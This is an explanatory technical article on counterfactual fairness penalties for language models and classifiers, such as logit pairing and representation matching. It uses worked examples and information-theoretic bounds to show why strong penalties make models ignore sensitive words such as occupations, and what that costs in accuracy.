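# How Fairness Penalties Can Teach Language Models to Ignore Sensitive Words

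## Counterfactual inputs and the penalties that match them

A language model is a program that continues text, and a single word in the prompt can change the tone of what it writes. In *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had GPT-2, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, write 1,000 continuations each of "My friend is a baker, and we" and "My friend is an accountant, and we". They used a Google tool to score how positive or negative the continuations were, and those for the baker were more positive. For a cut-off chosen at random on the sentiment scale, the share of continuations scoring above it differs between the two prompts by 13 percentage points on average.

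Someone designing a fair model would want to close that gap, since being an accountant does not make a friend worse company. The tone should be equal, but the subject matter should still differ. Among the sample continuations that Huang and colleagues print, one has the friends baking a cake from scratch and another, for the accountant, has them discussing taxation. Both are good continuations because they follow from the occupation. This dependence of a model's output on its input is called contextual conditioning, and a language model is not much use without it.

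The two prompts form a counterfactual pair, meaning two inputs that are identical except for one swapped word (the change from "a" to "an" is only grammar). The swapped word, called the sensitive token, names or signals an attribute such as an occupation, a country, a religion or a gender. One family of training methods tries to close gaps like the one above by penalising a model whenever it treats the two inputs differently.

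### Tokens, representations and logits

Software cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The network passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the list at every position, drawing on the positions before it. In the upper layers, the numbers at "baker" therefore also reflect "My friend is a". Each list that a layer produces is a vector called a hidden representation. The network computes everything it writes next from these vectors.

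To turn its final vector into a word, the network compares it with a stored vector for each word in its vocabulary. Course notes from Calvin University describe the comparison as a dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The sum is that word's score, or logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into an output distribution, a set of probabilities that add up to one. In an example from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the prompt is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To generate text, the program draws one token from the distribution, adds it to the prompt and repeats the process.

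A classifier sorts texts instead of continuing them, but it works in much the same way up to the last step. For a yes-or-no question, it needs only one logit, which a function called the sigmoid converts into a probability between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts the network's internal numbers to lower a task loss, which measures how badly the model does its job. For a language model, the usual task loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next in real text. If the next word after "So long and thanks for" was "all", the loss is 0.82. If it was "that", to which the example model gives a probability of only 0.08, the loss is 2.53. This loss doesn't distinguish knowledge from prejudice. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" might learn to associate professors only with male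 pronouns, and on such text that association lowers the loss.

### Counterfactual token fairness

The fairness condition behind the matching methods comes from work on classifiers. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, studied a model that estimates whether an internet comment is toxic. It gave "Some people are gay" a 98% chance of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% chance. They proposed a condition that rules this out, counterfactual token fairness:

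|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε, for every input x and every permitted swap x′

Here f(x) is the classifier's prediction for the text x, and x′ is the same text with one sensitive token exchanged for another from the designer's list. The number ε (epsilon) is the largest difference between the two predictions that the designer will tolerate. The toxicity model's gap on this pair is 0.96, so it fails for any ε below that. Setting ε to zero requires full invariance, meaning that the swap does not change the output. The condition covers only permitted swaps, so the designer can leave out those that change the right answer. If a text contains no word from the list, it has no counterfactuals, and the condition does not constrain the prediction.

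Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, had proposed a more demanding standard, under which a decision about a person should have the same probabilities in a world where that person had belonged to another group, with all the consequences of belonging to it. Working out those consequences takes a causal model of the world, whereas a token swap changes one word in the text. Group fairness compares whole populations, for instance by requiring equal error rates on comments that mention different groups. Garg and colleagues note that a classifier can pass that test while failing badly on individual pairs.

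A model that writes text has no single prediction f(x) to compare, so Huang and colleagues use the Wasserstein-1 distance to compare two distributions of sentiment scores, one for the continuations of each prompt. This distance is the average gap over random cut-offs described above, and it is 0.13 for the baker and the accountant. The model counts as fair if the distance is below ε for every pair. Comparing predicted probabilities is simpler and remains common for classifiers. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) uses this method and treats a distance of zero as perfect counterfactual fairness.

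### The objective and its two main forms

There is a crude way to satisfy the condition exactly. Replace every sensitive token with the same placeholder before the model sees the text, and no swap can change anything. Garg and colleagues call this blindness. Its cost is obvious, since the model can no longer tell one group from another even where it should. A penalty looks like a gentler option, because it leaves the word in place and only discourages the model from reacting to it. The general objective is

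total loss = task loss + λ × matching penalty

The matching penalty grows with the difference between the model's representations or outputs on a counterfactual pair. The penalty weight λ (lambda) sets how much extra task loss is acceptable for each one-unit reduction in that difference. When λ = 0, the model is trained on the task loss alone.

Huang and colleagues apply the penalty to hidden representations. They first train a language model in the usual way. Then they continue training on the part of the corpus that contains sensitive tokens, and for each such passage they make a copy, cut off at the sensitive token, with that token swapped. The penalty is the cosine distance between the two:

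d = 1 − (h̄(x) · h̄(x′)) / (‖h̄(x)‖ ‖h̄(x′)‖)

In this formula, x is the text up to and including the sensitive token, x′ is its swapped copy, and h̄ is the average of the vectors from the network's last two layers. The dot stands for the dot product and the double bars for a vector's length. Whatever the vectors' lengths, the distance is 0 when they point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Huang and colleagues chose the last layers because later layers carry higher-level meaning, including sentiment, and because averaging over too many layers made the difference very small and the penalty weak.

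Suppose the distance for some pair is 0.05. With λ = 1, the penalty adds 0.05 to the total, which is small beside a task loss of 0.82. With λ = 100, it adds 5, and training will then mainly make the vectors agree. The task loss can be computed only on the original text, because nobody knows how a news article about a baker would have continued if it had been about an accountant.

Counterfactual logit pairing, the method of Garg and colleagues, puts the penalty at the output of a classifier:

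total loss = Σ J(f(x), y) + λ Σ E |g(x) − g(x′)|

J is the task loss, which compares the prediction f(x) with the correct label y. g(x) is the logit, the number that the sigmoid turns into f(x). E is the average over the permitted swaps of x, and Σ is the sum over the training examples. To save computation, training uses one random swap per example instead of all of them.

Comparing logits instead of probabilities makes the penalty stricter than the fairness condition it is meant to enforce. Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by less than 0.01, which most designers would accept, but their logits differ by 2.3. The penalty therefore still counts differences that barely show in the model's predictions. The two penalties also have different scales, since a cosine distance cannot exceed 2 and a difference of logits has no upper limit. Huang and colleagues report results for λ between 1 and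 100 with their cosine penalty, and Garg and colleagues for λ between 0.05 and 5, but because the scales differ, these ranges don't show which penalty is milder.

Logit pairing is also available in TensorFlow Model Remediation, a public library of tools for reducing bias in machine-learning models, as Radharapu (2023) announced in *counterfactual logit pairing*. The worked example deletes sensitive words instead of swapping them, so that "I'm a gay person" becomes "I'm a person", and it penalises the squared difference between outputs. TensorFlow also supplies absolute-difference and cosine versions. The penalty's weight defaults to 1.0, and Radharapu suggests trying a range of values to explore the trade-off between task performance and the rate at which decisions flip. The penalty needs no labels, so a developer can apply it to unannotated text, but it therefore contains no information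 about the right answer for either member of a pair. TensorFlow's *Counterfactual Logit Pairing for Model Remediation* warns against using the method where an identity term legitimately changes the prediction.

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) apply the same objective to a chat model in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They train a model with 4 billion parameters on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Their task loss comes from reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. They add a penalty of λ times the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is zero when they are identical. The penalty compares the next-token distributions under the two prompts at each token of a response. Demir and colleagues apply it only to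 pairs that they have labelled as deserving the same answer. Even for these pairs, they call it stricter than their definition of fairness, because it also penalises harmless differences such as names and pronouns.

### Why match representations

Penalising differences in the model's internal vectors is an indirect way to reduce differences in sentiment. The direct approach would be to generate texts from both prompts, score their sentiment and penalise the gap, but Huang and colleagues rule this out because it would take too much computation. In their evaluation they sampled 1,000 continuations per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long. Doing the same in training would take up to 100,000 next-token computations for one pair, and their penalised training on news text ran for 50,000 steps with 16 sequences in each. Comparing internal vectors takes one pass over each member of the pair.

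The computation needed to score finished texts is a reason to avoid that method, but it is a weak argument against matching outputs in general. Demir and colleagues compare next-token distributions along a single response, so they don't need a thousand samples.

Huang and colleagues' other reason is that one penalty can cover every measure of bias, so the designer does not have to build a detector for each. The probabilities of all future text depend on the hidden representations, so if these agree for the baker and the accountant, the continuations should also agree, in sentiment and on any other measure. The match is only approximate because the penalty applies to two layers, while later predictions also depend on lower ones.

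Dong and Quan (2026), in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness*, give another reason to work inside the model. They study tabular data, such as insurance records, and argue that penalizing predictions restricts the whole model and may hurt its performance. They instead penalize attention weights, which govern how much each feature draws on the others. The argument applies poorly to the language-model case because the last two layers are right next to the output. Forcing those layers to agree across inputs probably restricts the model about as much as forcing the predictions to agree.

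The generality also causes a problem, because "anything else" includes the subject matter. If λ is too large, the model can satisfy the penalty by ignoring the sensitive token altogether. It then continues both prompts in much the same way, and the text no longer relates to bakers or accountants.

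## Why ignoring the sensitive token satisfies the penalty

A matching penalty depends only on the difference between what a model computes for the two members of a pair, so it is zero when the two representations are the same. Everything the network computes from them is then the same too. A model that never uses the sensitive token treats "My friend is a baker, and we" as if the occupation were blank. It computes the same vectors when "a baker" is replaced with "an accountant", so its penalty is zero on this pair and on every other pair in the list, whatever the value of λ. Huang and colleagues call such a model "completely fair", and by their measure it is, but it can no longer use the occupation to decide what to write next.

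A model can give exactly equal output for every occupation only by ignoring the occupation word. A swap changes that word and leaves the rest of the prompt, "My friend is a ___, and we", the same. If every occupation yields the same output, then the rest of the prompt determines the output. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) prove the general version in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*: a function is invariant to an attribute if and only if it uses only the part of the input that the attribute does not affect. That part can be very small. According to *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023), if the attribute influences every variable, then in almost all causal models with discrete variables, the only invariant functions are constants. Token swaps avoid this extreme because they hold the rest of the text fixed, even though a real change of occupation would change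 much of what people write about someone.

The penalty also doesn't distinguish unfair uses of the token from legitimate ones. Differences in tone and subject matter both move the vectors apart and raise the penalty. *FairLangProc* (2025), a Python package of fairness methods for language models, includes a penalty on the distance between the embeddings of counterfactual pairs. The user supplies a model, a tokenizer and a list of word pairs. None of these specifies which differences between a baker and an accountant should be preserved.

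The same penalty can also be applied to pairs that should not match. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) introduced logit pairing in *Adversarial Logit Pairing* to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause errors. As a control, they paired training images at random, so that the penalty pushed the model towards giving, say, a 3 and a 7 the same logits. To their surprise, this produced high robustness on two datasets of digits. Whatever the explanation, the result shows that the penalty does not depend on the pairs being equivalent, so whoever draws up the list of pairs has to judge whether they are.

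### The baker and the accountant in numbers

A small example shows how strong the penalty must be before a model drops the token. Suppose the next word is either "kitchen" or something else. In the training text, "kitchen" follows the baker prompt with probability 0.9 and the accountant prompt with probability 0.1. The model has one adjustable number, s. It gives "kitchen" a logit of +s after "baker" and −s after "accountant", and the sigmoid function σ turns these into the probabilities σ(s) and 1 − σ(s). Ordinary training settles at σ(s) = 0.9, so s is about 2.2.

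Now add the absolute penalty that counterfactual logit pairing uses. The two logits differ by 2s, so for s ≥ 0 the average loss per example is

L(s) = −0.9 ln σ(s) − 0.1 ln(1 − σ(s)) + λ · 2s

The slope of the task loss is σ(s) − 0.9 and the slope of the penalty is 2λ. At the minimum they cancel:

σ(s) = 0.9 − 2λ

With λ = 0.1, the model gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.7 after "baker" and 0.3 after "accountant". With λ = 0.2, both probabilities are exactly 0.5. The logits are then zero for both prompts and the model ignores the occupation. Raising λ further changes nothing, because the penalty is already zero.

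The threshold is finite because the slope of the task loss is limited. Near s = 0, a small step away from zero lowers the task loss by 0.4 times the length of the step and raises the penalty term by 2λ times that length. Once 2λ reaches 0.4, no step reduces the total loss. Stronger evidence in the training text raises the threshold only a little. If "kitchen" always followed "baker" and never followed "accountant", the slope at zero would be 0.5, and λ = 0.25 would still be enough to remove the distinction.

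Researchers use much larger weights than these. In Garg and colleagues' toxicity classifier, swapping an identity term in a short non-toxic comment changed the predicted probability by an average of 0.140 without the penalty, 0.071 at λ = 0.05, 0.007 at λ = 1 and 0.002 at λ = 5. A real network has far more than one adjustable number, so the thresholds do not carry over directly, but the gap nearly closed at a moderate weight.

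A squared penalty behaves differently. The term becomes λ(2s)², or 4λs², with slope 8λs, and the minimum satisfies

σ(s) = 0.9 − 8λs

At s = 0, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.9 for every λ, so zero is never the solution. The penalty shrinks s towards zero without reaching it.

| λ | P("kitchen") after "baker", absolute penalty | P("kitchen") after "baker", squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
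| 0 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| 0.05 | 0.800 | 0.651 |
| 0.1 | 0.700 | 0.594 |
| 0.2 | 0.500 | 0.554 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.512 |
| 10 | 0.500 | 0.501 |

At low weights the squared penalty is the stronger of the two, because it grows fastest while the gap is large. Its effect then weakens as the gap closes. The cosine distance behaves like the squared penalty, since it is roughly θ²/2 for two vectors separated by a small angle θ. With the penalty of Huang and colleagues, the occupation's influence should therefore fade gradually as λ rises, with no sharp point at which it disappears. For a reader of the output, a probability of 0.501 is practically the same as 0.5.

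The example also shows when a well-chosen λ can work. Suppose the training text is also biased in tone, so that a cheerful word comes next with probability 0.6 after "baker" and 0.4 after "accountant", and the model predicts this with a separate pair of logits, +t and −t. The same calculation gives σ(t) = 0.6 − 2λ. At λ = 0.05 the difference in tone is gone, while "kitchen" still has a probability of 0.8 after "baker", so the penalty has removed the bias and kept most of the legitimate association. This only works because the stereotype in the example is weaker than the legitimate association. If the stereotype were stronger, the legitimate association would disappear first, and no value of λ would remove the bias without removing the association too.

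### Why the task loss is a weak defence

With no task loss at all, there is an even cruder way to make the penalty zero, which is to give every input the same output. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, show the pull in this direction for image classifiers. Write each logit as a common scale γ times some other number. The squared pairing penalty is then proportional to γ², so training on it always pushes γ towards zero. At γ = 0 all logits vanish and the penalty is at its minimum. In their experiment, the variance of the logits was 4.02 with logit pairing and 8.31 with the same adversarial training but no pairing. The logits shrank but did not collapse, because the task loss is low only if different classes get different logits. (Collapse to a constant is a familiar problem in self-supervised learning, where models train without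 labels.)

Total collapse would greatly increase a language model's task loss. A model with one fixed output distribution could not use context to predict the next token, such as "York" after "New", so its loss would be higher at nearly every token.

Ignoring one occupation raises the average loss much less. In the example above, it raises the loss on the word "kitchen" or its alternative from 0.33 to 0.69, which is a lot for one word. But if only one word in a thousand depends on the occupation this strongly, the average loss rises by less than 0.0004. Researchers usually report perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, and that increase would raise a perplexity of 17.9 to 17.91.

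Huang and colleagues' news model had a perplexity of 17.9 without the penalty. On test articles that contain an occupation from their list, perplexity was 18.0 without the penalty and 17.9 with it at λ = 10. With this penalty, the share of generated continuations that an automatic measure counted as relevant to the prompt fell from 17.9% to 7.3%, so the loss of context had hardly affected the task loss.

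Part of the reason is probably that long texts repeat information. An article about a baker also mentions bread, ovens and early mornings, so the model can infer the occupation from those words and depends less on the word "baker". A short prompt lacks these extra clues.

Some evidence from another task suggests that matching penalties remove weak signals first. *Improving Robustness of Task Oriented Dialog Systems* (2019) adapted logit pairing to software that interprets users' requests. Random pairing performed very poorly, and a modified version still lowered accuracy on both ordinary and adversarial test sentences. The paper suggests that the penalty may have kept the model from using helpful features that correlate only weakly with the right answer. The experiment did not isolate this effect, but the hypothesis agrees with the arithmetic above, because a penalty weighted by λ more easily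 outweighs the benefit of a feature that lowers the task loss only a little.

### Zero penalty without invariance

A model that ignores the token always has a zero penalty. Under some penalties, a model can also have a zero penalty without ignoring the token, because most penalties compare only some of the numbers the network computes.

Cosine distance compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. The vectors (2, 1) and (4, 2) point the same way, so the distance between them is zero. Length still affects the model's predictions, because the logits are dot products with the final vector, and doubling that vector doubles every logit. If the logit for "kitchen" is 1 higher than the logit for "office", doubling the vector makes it 2 higher and raises the probability of "kitchen" in a choice between the two from 0.73 to 0.88. Changing only the length can strengthen or weaken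 a preference but cannot reverse it. Many transformers also rescale their vectors at each layer, which limits the effect further.

Larger differences in prediction can go unpenalized because Huang and colleagues compare the mean of the last two layers, while the network predicts from the last layer alone. Suppose the vectors at "baker" are (1, 3) in the second-last layer and (3, 1) in the last, and at "accountant" they are swapped. Both means are (2, 2), so the penalty is zero. If the stored vector for "kitchen" is (1, −1), its logit is +2 after "baker" and −2 after "accountant". The sigmoid turns these into 0.88 and 0.12, a difference almost as large as the one in the training text. The penalty allows arrangements like this one, but they would require some coordination between the layers, and nobody has shown that training finds them.

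The largest gap comes from where the penalty applies. Huang and colleagues trained a Transformer-XL, a design that Dai, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Transformer-XL* (2019) for text longer than a fixed window. Each layer of this network draws on the layer directly below it, at the current position and at earlier ones, as the survey *Efficient Transformers* (2020) describes. The news model has 48 layers, and the penalty compares only layers 47 and 48 at the sensitive token. In "My friend is a baker, and we", the top layer at "baker" is used only to predict the next token, the comma. At later positions, layer 47 at "baker" feeds only the top layer. But layer 10 at "we" draws on layer 9 at "baker", which the penalty does not cover. Even if the two vectors at the occupation matched perfectly, the rest of the sentence could still be about baking.

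In training, the model seems to have learned to ignore the token, since Huang and colleagues report that at λ = 1000 it wrote nearly the same text for different occupations. A likely reason is that the easiest way to make the upper layers agree is to make the lower ones agree first, which leaves little information about the occupation for later positions to use. Garg and colleagues found something similar in their classifier's embeddings of identity terms, the lists of numbers the network starts from before it takes any context into account. The average cosine similarity between pairs of these terms was 0.25 in the ordinary model and 0.87 after training with λ = 5. This evidence is indirect, because their model was a convolutional network with the penalty on its output, but it shows that a penalty near the top of a network can make these terms less distinct at the bottom.

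The penalty also covers only the words on its list. Garg and colleagues trained on 35 identity terms and held out 12 others. At λ = 5, the average change in prediction fell from 0.140 to 0.002 for the listed terms, but only from 0.091 to 0.076 for the held-out terms. The classifier had learned to ignore the listed words but remained sensitive to others that name the same kinds of group.

Penalties on outputs give a stronger guarantee. If two prompts give the same next-token distribution after every possible beginning of an answer, they also give the same distribution over whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Zero penalty therefore means that the model ignores the token for the pairs in question.

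This holds only at exactly zero, and small differences accumulate. If two answers have a 1% chance of diverging at each token, the chance that they are still identical after 300 tokens is about 5%. Once they diverge, each answer continues from different text, but the penalty compares the two prompts only when the answer so far is the same. Demir and colleagues observed this drift in a model they trained with λ = 0.1. They asked it about the role of a male and of a female "change management executive". The average divergence between next-token distributions was only 0.007, yet the answer about the woman made gender inclusion a central part of her job, and the answer about the man had a passage on why gender doesn't matter. The same model did well on tests that require a single forced choice.

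### Optimisation or specification

When a penalised model ignores the occupation, either training has failed to find a better solution that the objective allows, or ignoring the occupation scores better under the objective. A better training procedure helps only in the first case.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, analyse a clear case of the first kind. They want a model to behave equally safely whether a request comes as a multiple-choice question, which a program can grade, or as an open-ended prompt, which only an unreliable judge can grade. Their penalty compares how well the model does in the two formats and leaves the outputs themselves free to differ. If R₁ is the expected loss in the gradable format and R₂ the higher loss in the open one, the objective is

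½(R₁ + R₂) + (λ/4)(R₁ − R₂)²

Training can shrink the gap by improving the worse format or by damaging the better one. Wang and colleagues prove that once λ exceeds 1/(R₂ − R₁), there is generally a change to the model that lowers the total loss while making the better format worse. With losses of 0.2 and 0.7, that happens above λ = 2. But a model that did well in both formats would also have zero penalty, so the goal itself is sound. Their remedy is a stop-gradient, which treats R₁ as a fixed target during each update. The penalty can then act only on the worse format, although the rest of the objective may still affect both.

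No model can have a zero penalty and still distinguish the baker from the accountant, because equal outputs require the same probability of "kitchen" for both prompts. The best shared value is 0.5. This result is not a failure of training, since 0.5 is the exact minimum of the objective in the calculation above. A stop-gradient would not prevent it either. If training treated the other prompt's logit as fixed, the slope of the penalty would be λ instead of 2λ, and the model would ignore the occupation from λ = 0.4 instead of 0.2.

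Optimisation may still be to blame, because the penalty has gaps. A model could pass information about the occupation on through its lower layers while its upper layers agreed at the occupation token. It could then have zero penalty and a low task loss, giving a lower total loss than it would get by ignoring the occupation. If training still produces a model that ignores the occupation, the optimiser has, strictly speaking, missed a better solution.

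But that better solution would not be fair. The lower layers would pass on the baker's more positive tone along with the baking, because both help to predict the training text. At a high weight, a penalty without gaps is lowest for a model that ignores the occupation, and a penalty with gaps may be lowest for a model that keeps the original bias. Better optimisation leads to one of these two models. A designer can sometimes find an acceptable model in between by tuning λ, as in the example where the tone was the weaker association, but that depends on the training text, not on the penalty. So the problem is mainly how the penalty is specified.

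Correcting this requires information from outside the penalty. Demir and colleagues supply some by labelling their pairs, though they admit that the labels encode contestable judgements. Each label also applies to a whole pair, which is too coarse for the baker and the accountant, whose continuations should match in tone but differ in subject.

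## What matching costs in accuracy

A model that ignores a word loses the information the word carries about the text that follows. A short calculation gives the minimum loss, which holds for any model and training method. Let A be the sensitive token, C the rest of the prompt (the context), and Y what the model predicts, such as the next word or a label.

### The price of an exact match

An invariant model has to give a single distribution q for each context, whichever token fills the gap. Among training texts with context c, let p(a|c) be the share in which the token is a. Over all these texts together, Y has the distribution

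p(y|c) = Σ p(a|c) p(y|c, a), summed over the tokens a

The model's average log loss on these texts is −Σ p(y|c) ln q(y), which is lowest when q equals p(y|c). The best invariant predictor therefore averages the predictions an unrestricted model would make for each token, giving more weight to tokens that are more common in that context.

The loss that remains is the entropy H(Y|C), the average uncertainty about Y for someone who knows only the context. An unrestricted model also has the token and can reach the lower value H(Y|C, A). The difference is the price of invariance:

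I(Y;A|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|C, A)

This quantity is the conditional mutual information between the target and the token. It measures how much, on average, learning the token reduces uncertainty about the target once the rest of the prompt is known. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms.

In the earlier example, "kitchen" follows "baker" with probability 0.9 and "accountant" with probability 0.1. If the two occupations are equally common, the entropy is 0.325 nats with the occupation and 0.693 without it, so ignoring the occupation adds 0.368 nats for that word.

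Matching raises the average loss less when one occupation dominates, but most of the increase then comes from texts about the rarer one. Suppose 90% of the texts are about bakers. The mixture gives "kitchen" a probability of 0.82 for both occupations, and the average increase in loss falls to 0.146 nats. The loss rises by only 0.025 nats on texts about bakers but by 1.238 nats on texts about accountants. The best invariant model writes about accountants as if they were bakers, and this is hard to detect from its average loss.

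Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, prove the corresponding result for the causal standard of Kusner and colleagues, where the counterfactual changes a person's group and everything that follows from it. They assume that a person's unobserved background traits, U, are independent of group membership and can be recovered from the person's group and observed features. Matching then increases the expected loss by I(A;Y|U). A token swap needs neither assumption, because the context is observed and the swap leaves it unchanged. For squared error, the increase is the variance of the attribute times the average squared difference between the two correct predictions. For the baker and the accountant, that is 0.25 × 0.8², or 0.16.

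The proof also suggests a method, which is to run an ordinary classifier on both the input and its counterfactual and average the two outputs. If the classifier is optimal, the average is the best possible invariant predictor. On synthetic data with known counterfactuals, this method had the lowest error of those that reached perfect fairness. Zhou and colleagues also show that training on counterfactual copies that keep the original label leads to the same mixture, so adding swapped copies to the training text doesn't avoid the loss of accuracy. For example, if the copy of an article about a baker changes only "baker" to "accountant", the model learns to associate accountants with baking.

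### What the price implies for λ

The same quantity limits how large the matching penalty can be once training has reached its optimum. Write T for the task loss and P for the penalty, so that training minimises T + λP. The best invariant predictor has P = 0 and T = H(Y|C). If the network can represent that predictor, the minimum of T + λP is at most H(Y|C). No model can have a task loss below H(Y|C, A). Subtracting one from the other gives

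λP ≤ I(Y;A|C)

With the absolute penalty and λ = 0.1, the logits in the kitchen example still differ by 1.69 at the optimum, so λP is 0.17, which is within the limit of 0.368.

The argument bounds the sum of λP and the extra task loss, so even a very large λ cannot raise the task loss at the optimum by more than I(Y;A|C). If the task loss rises by more than this, either training has not found the optimum or the network cannot represent the best invariant predictor.

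The bound is most useful for warning that λ is too large. To keep a legitimate difference of size d, measured on the penalty's scale, a designer needs λ to be at most I(Y;A|C)/d. For example, keeping the probability of "kitchen" at 0.8 after "baker" and 0.2 after "accountant" requires the logits to differ by 2.77, so λ can't exceed 0.13. Even a λ below that limit can be too large, since the value that gives those probabilities is 0.05. Setting λ = I(Y;A|C)/δ is always enough to reduce the penalty to δ, but it can be far more than needed. For δ = 0.01, the formula gives a λ of 37, although 0.2 already removes the difference completely.

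The effect of λ also depends on whether the program sums the task loss over a passage or averages it over tokens. Suppose only one word in a 1,000-token passage depends on the occupation, and the program computes a cosine penalty once per passage with λ = 10. If the task loss is summed, matching the two vectors raises it by 0.368, and they may still be about 16 degrees apart after training. If it is averaged, the increase is 0.000368, and the angle cannot exceed half a degree. A published value of λ therefore means little without this detail. A designer can estimate the increase beforehand by training one model on ordinary text and another on text with a placeholder for every sensitive token, then comparing their losses on new text.

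Matching the groups' predictions partway loses proportionally much less accuracy than matching them fully. Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, study predicted scores under squared error. They measure unfairness as the squared distance between the groups' predictions and a common compromise. If the designer tolerates a fraction α of the original unfairness, the best predictor adds (1 − √α)² times as much error as a full match would. Halving the unfairness adds under 9% of the full match's error, while removing the last hundredth of the original unfairness adds 19%. For the baker and the accountant, moving the predictions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 removes three quarters of the unfairness and adds 0.04 to the error, compared with 0.16 for a full match. Similarly, Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic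 Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, find that allowing representations in general to leak a little information about the attribute can make them more useful.

Estimating the fair predictor from limited data reduces accuracy further. Generali Lince and colleagues prove that in the worst case the excess error shrinks no faster than n^(−1/3), where n is the number of examples, so halving it takes at least eight times as much data.

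### Matching whole groups

Much of the research on fair representations matches groups instead of pairs. It requires the representations of all the texts about women, taken together, to have the same distribution as the representations of all the texts about men. No individual text needs a counterpart. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove a simple lower bound for this kind of matching. A group's base rate is the share of its members whose correct label is positive. If the representations have the same distribution in both groups, then

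error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |base rate 0 − base rate 1|

A classifier that works from these representations must predict "positive" at the same rate, r, in both groups. If r differs from a group's base rate, some predictions for that group must be wrong, and the group's error rate is at least |base rate − r|. The gap between the two base rates is at most the sum of their distances from r, so the two groups' error rates must add up to at least that gap.

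With base rates of 0.5 and 0.2, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.3, so at least one group has an error rate of 15% or more. This holds even if the original data contain enough information to classify everyone correctly. With r = 0.35, a classifier that has this information would wrongly reject 15% of the first group and wrongly accept 15% of the second. With r = 0.5, it could make no errors in the first group and have a 30% error rate in the second. Its overall accuracy would still be 97% if the second group made up a tenth of the population.

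Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, give the equivalent bound for log loss when the input determines both the label and the group. The extra loss is at least the gap in base rates times the entropy of group membership. For two equally large groups with the base rates above, that is 0.3 × 0.693, or 0.208 nats. The bound can be understood by ranking each group with its positives first and matching people by rank. The top 20% are positive in both groups, the bottom 50% are negative in both, and the 30% in between are positive in one group and negative in the other. For that 30%, a representation that hides the group leaves the label as uncertain as a coin toss.

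A better algorithm cannot get below these limits. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for a wide range of group fairness measures. It finds that the best available trade-offs depend on the population, the decision maker's goals and the fairness measure, but not on whether the designer intervenes before, during or after training.

Approximate matching weakens the bound by the remaining difference in the rates of positive predictions. Zhao and Gordon tested this on US census records, where 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women earned at least $50,000. They trained a classifier against an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's gender from the representation, and varied the adversary's weight.

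| Adversary's weight | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the two groups' errors | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.157 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.201 |

Up to a weight of 5, the classifier became much more equal and lost little accuracy. Raising the weight to 50 closed the gap by only another 0.004 but added 0.065 to the sum of the errors. Overall error was then about halfway to 24.6%, the error rate of a classifier that answers "no" for everyone. The theorem doesn't explain this last rise, because its lower bound there is only about 0.17. The rise came from setting the adversary's weight too high, which can also happen with λ.

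### Where the two kinds of matching disagree

The theorem does not apply to token swaps. Suppose a classifier has to recognise nurses from short biographies, such as "She works night shifts on a hospital ward". If the description of the work (C) is enough to determine whether someone is a nurse (Y), the pronoun (A) adds no information. I(Y;A|C) is then zero, and matching predictions across pairs that differ only in the pronoun does not reduce accuracy. But if half of the women and a fifth of the men in the data are nurses, predicting "nurse" at the same rate for both groups means that their error rates must sum to at least 0.3.

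Now suppose the classifier has to predict whether a person's day fits their job. The data contain four equally common sentences, in which a baker or an accountant spends the day on bread or on tax returns. Half of the sentences about each occupation fit, so the base rates are equal. A representation that records only "fits" or "does not fit" has the same distribution for both occupations and classifies every sentence correctly, so group matching doesn't reduce accuracy. But swapping the occupation always reverses the right answer, and an invariant model gives the same prediction before and after the swap. It therefore does no better than chance, which raises its error from 0 to 50% and its log loss by 0.693 nats.

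Researchers have disagreed about how much counterfactual fairness differs from demographic parity, which means equal rates of positive predictions across groups. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that every counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies demographic parity, and that any algorithm satisfying demographic parity can be made counterfactually fair with a trivial change. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, replied that the first claim holds only in a special case and the second is false. His counterexample scores people by how far they are above or below their own group's average, adjusted for the group's spread, so both groups have the same distribution of scores. But whether a particular person would have kept her score in the other group depends on how her actual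 and counterfactual results are correlated, which no data can reveal.

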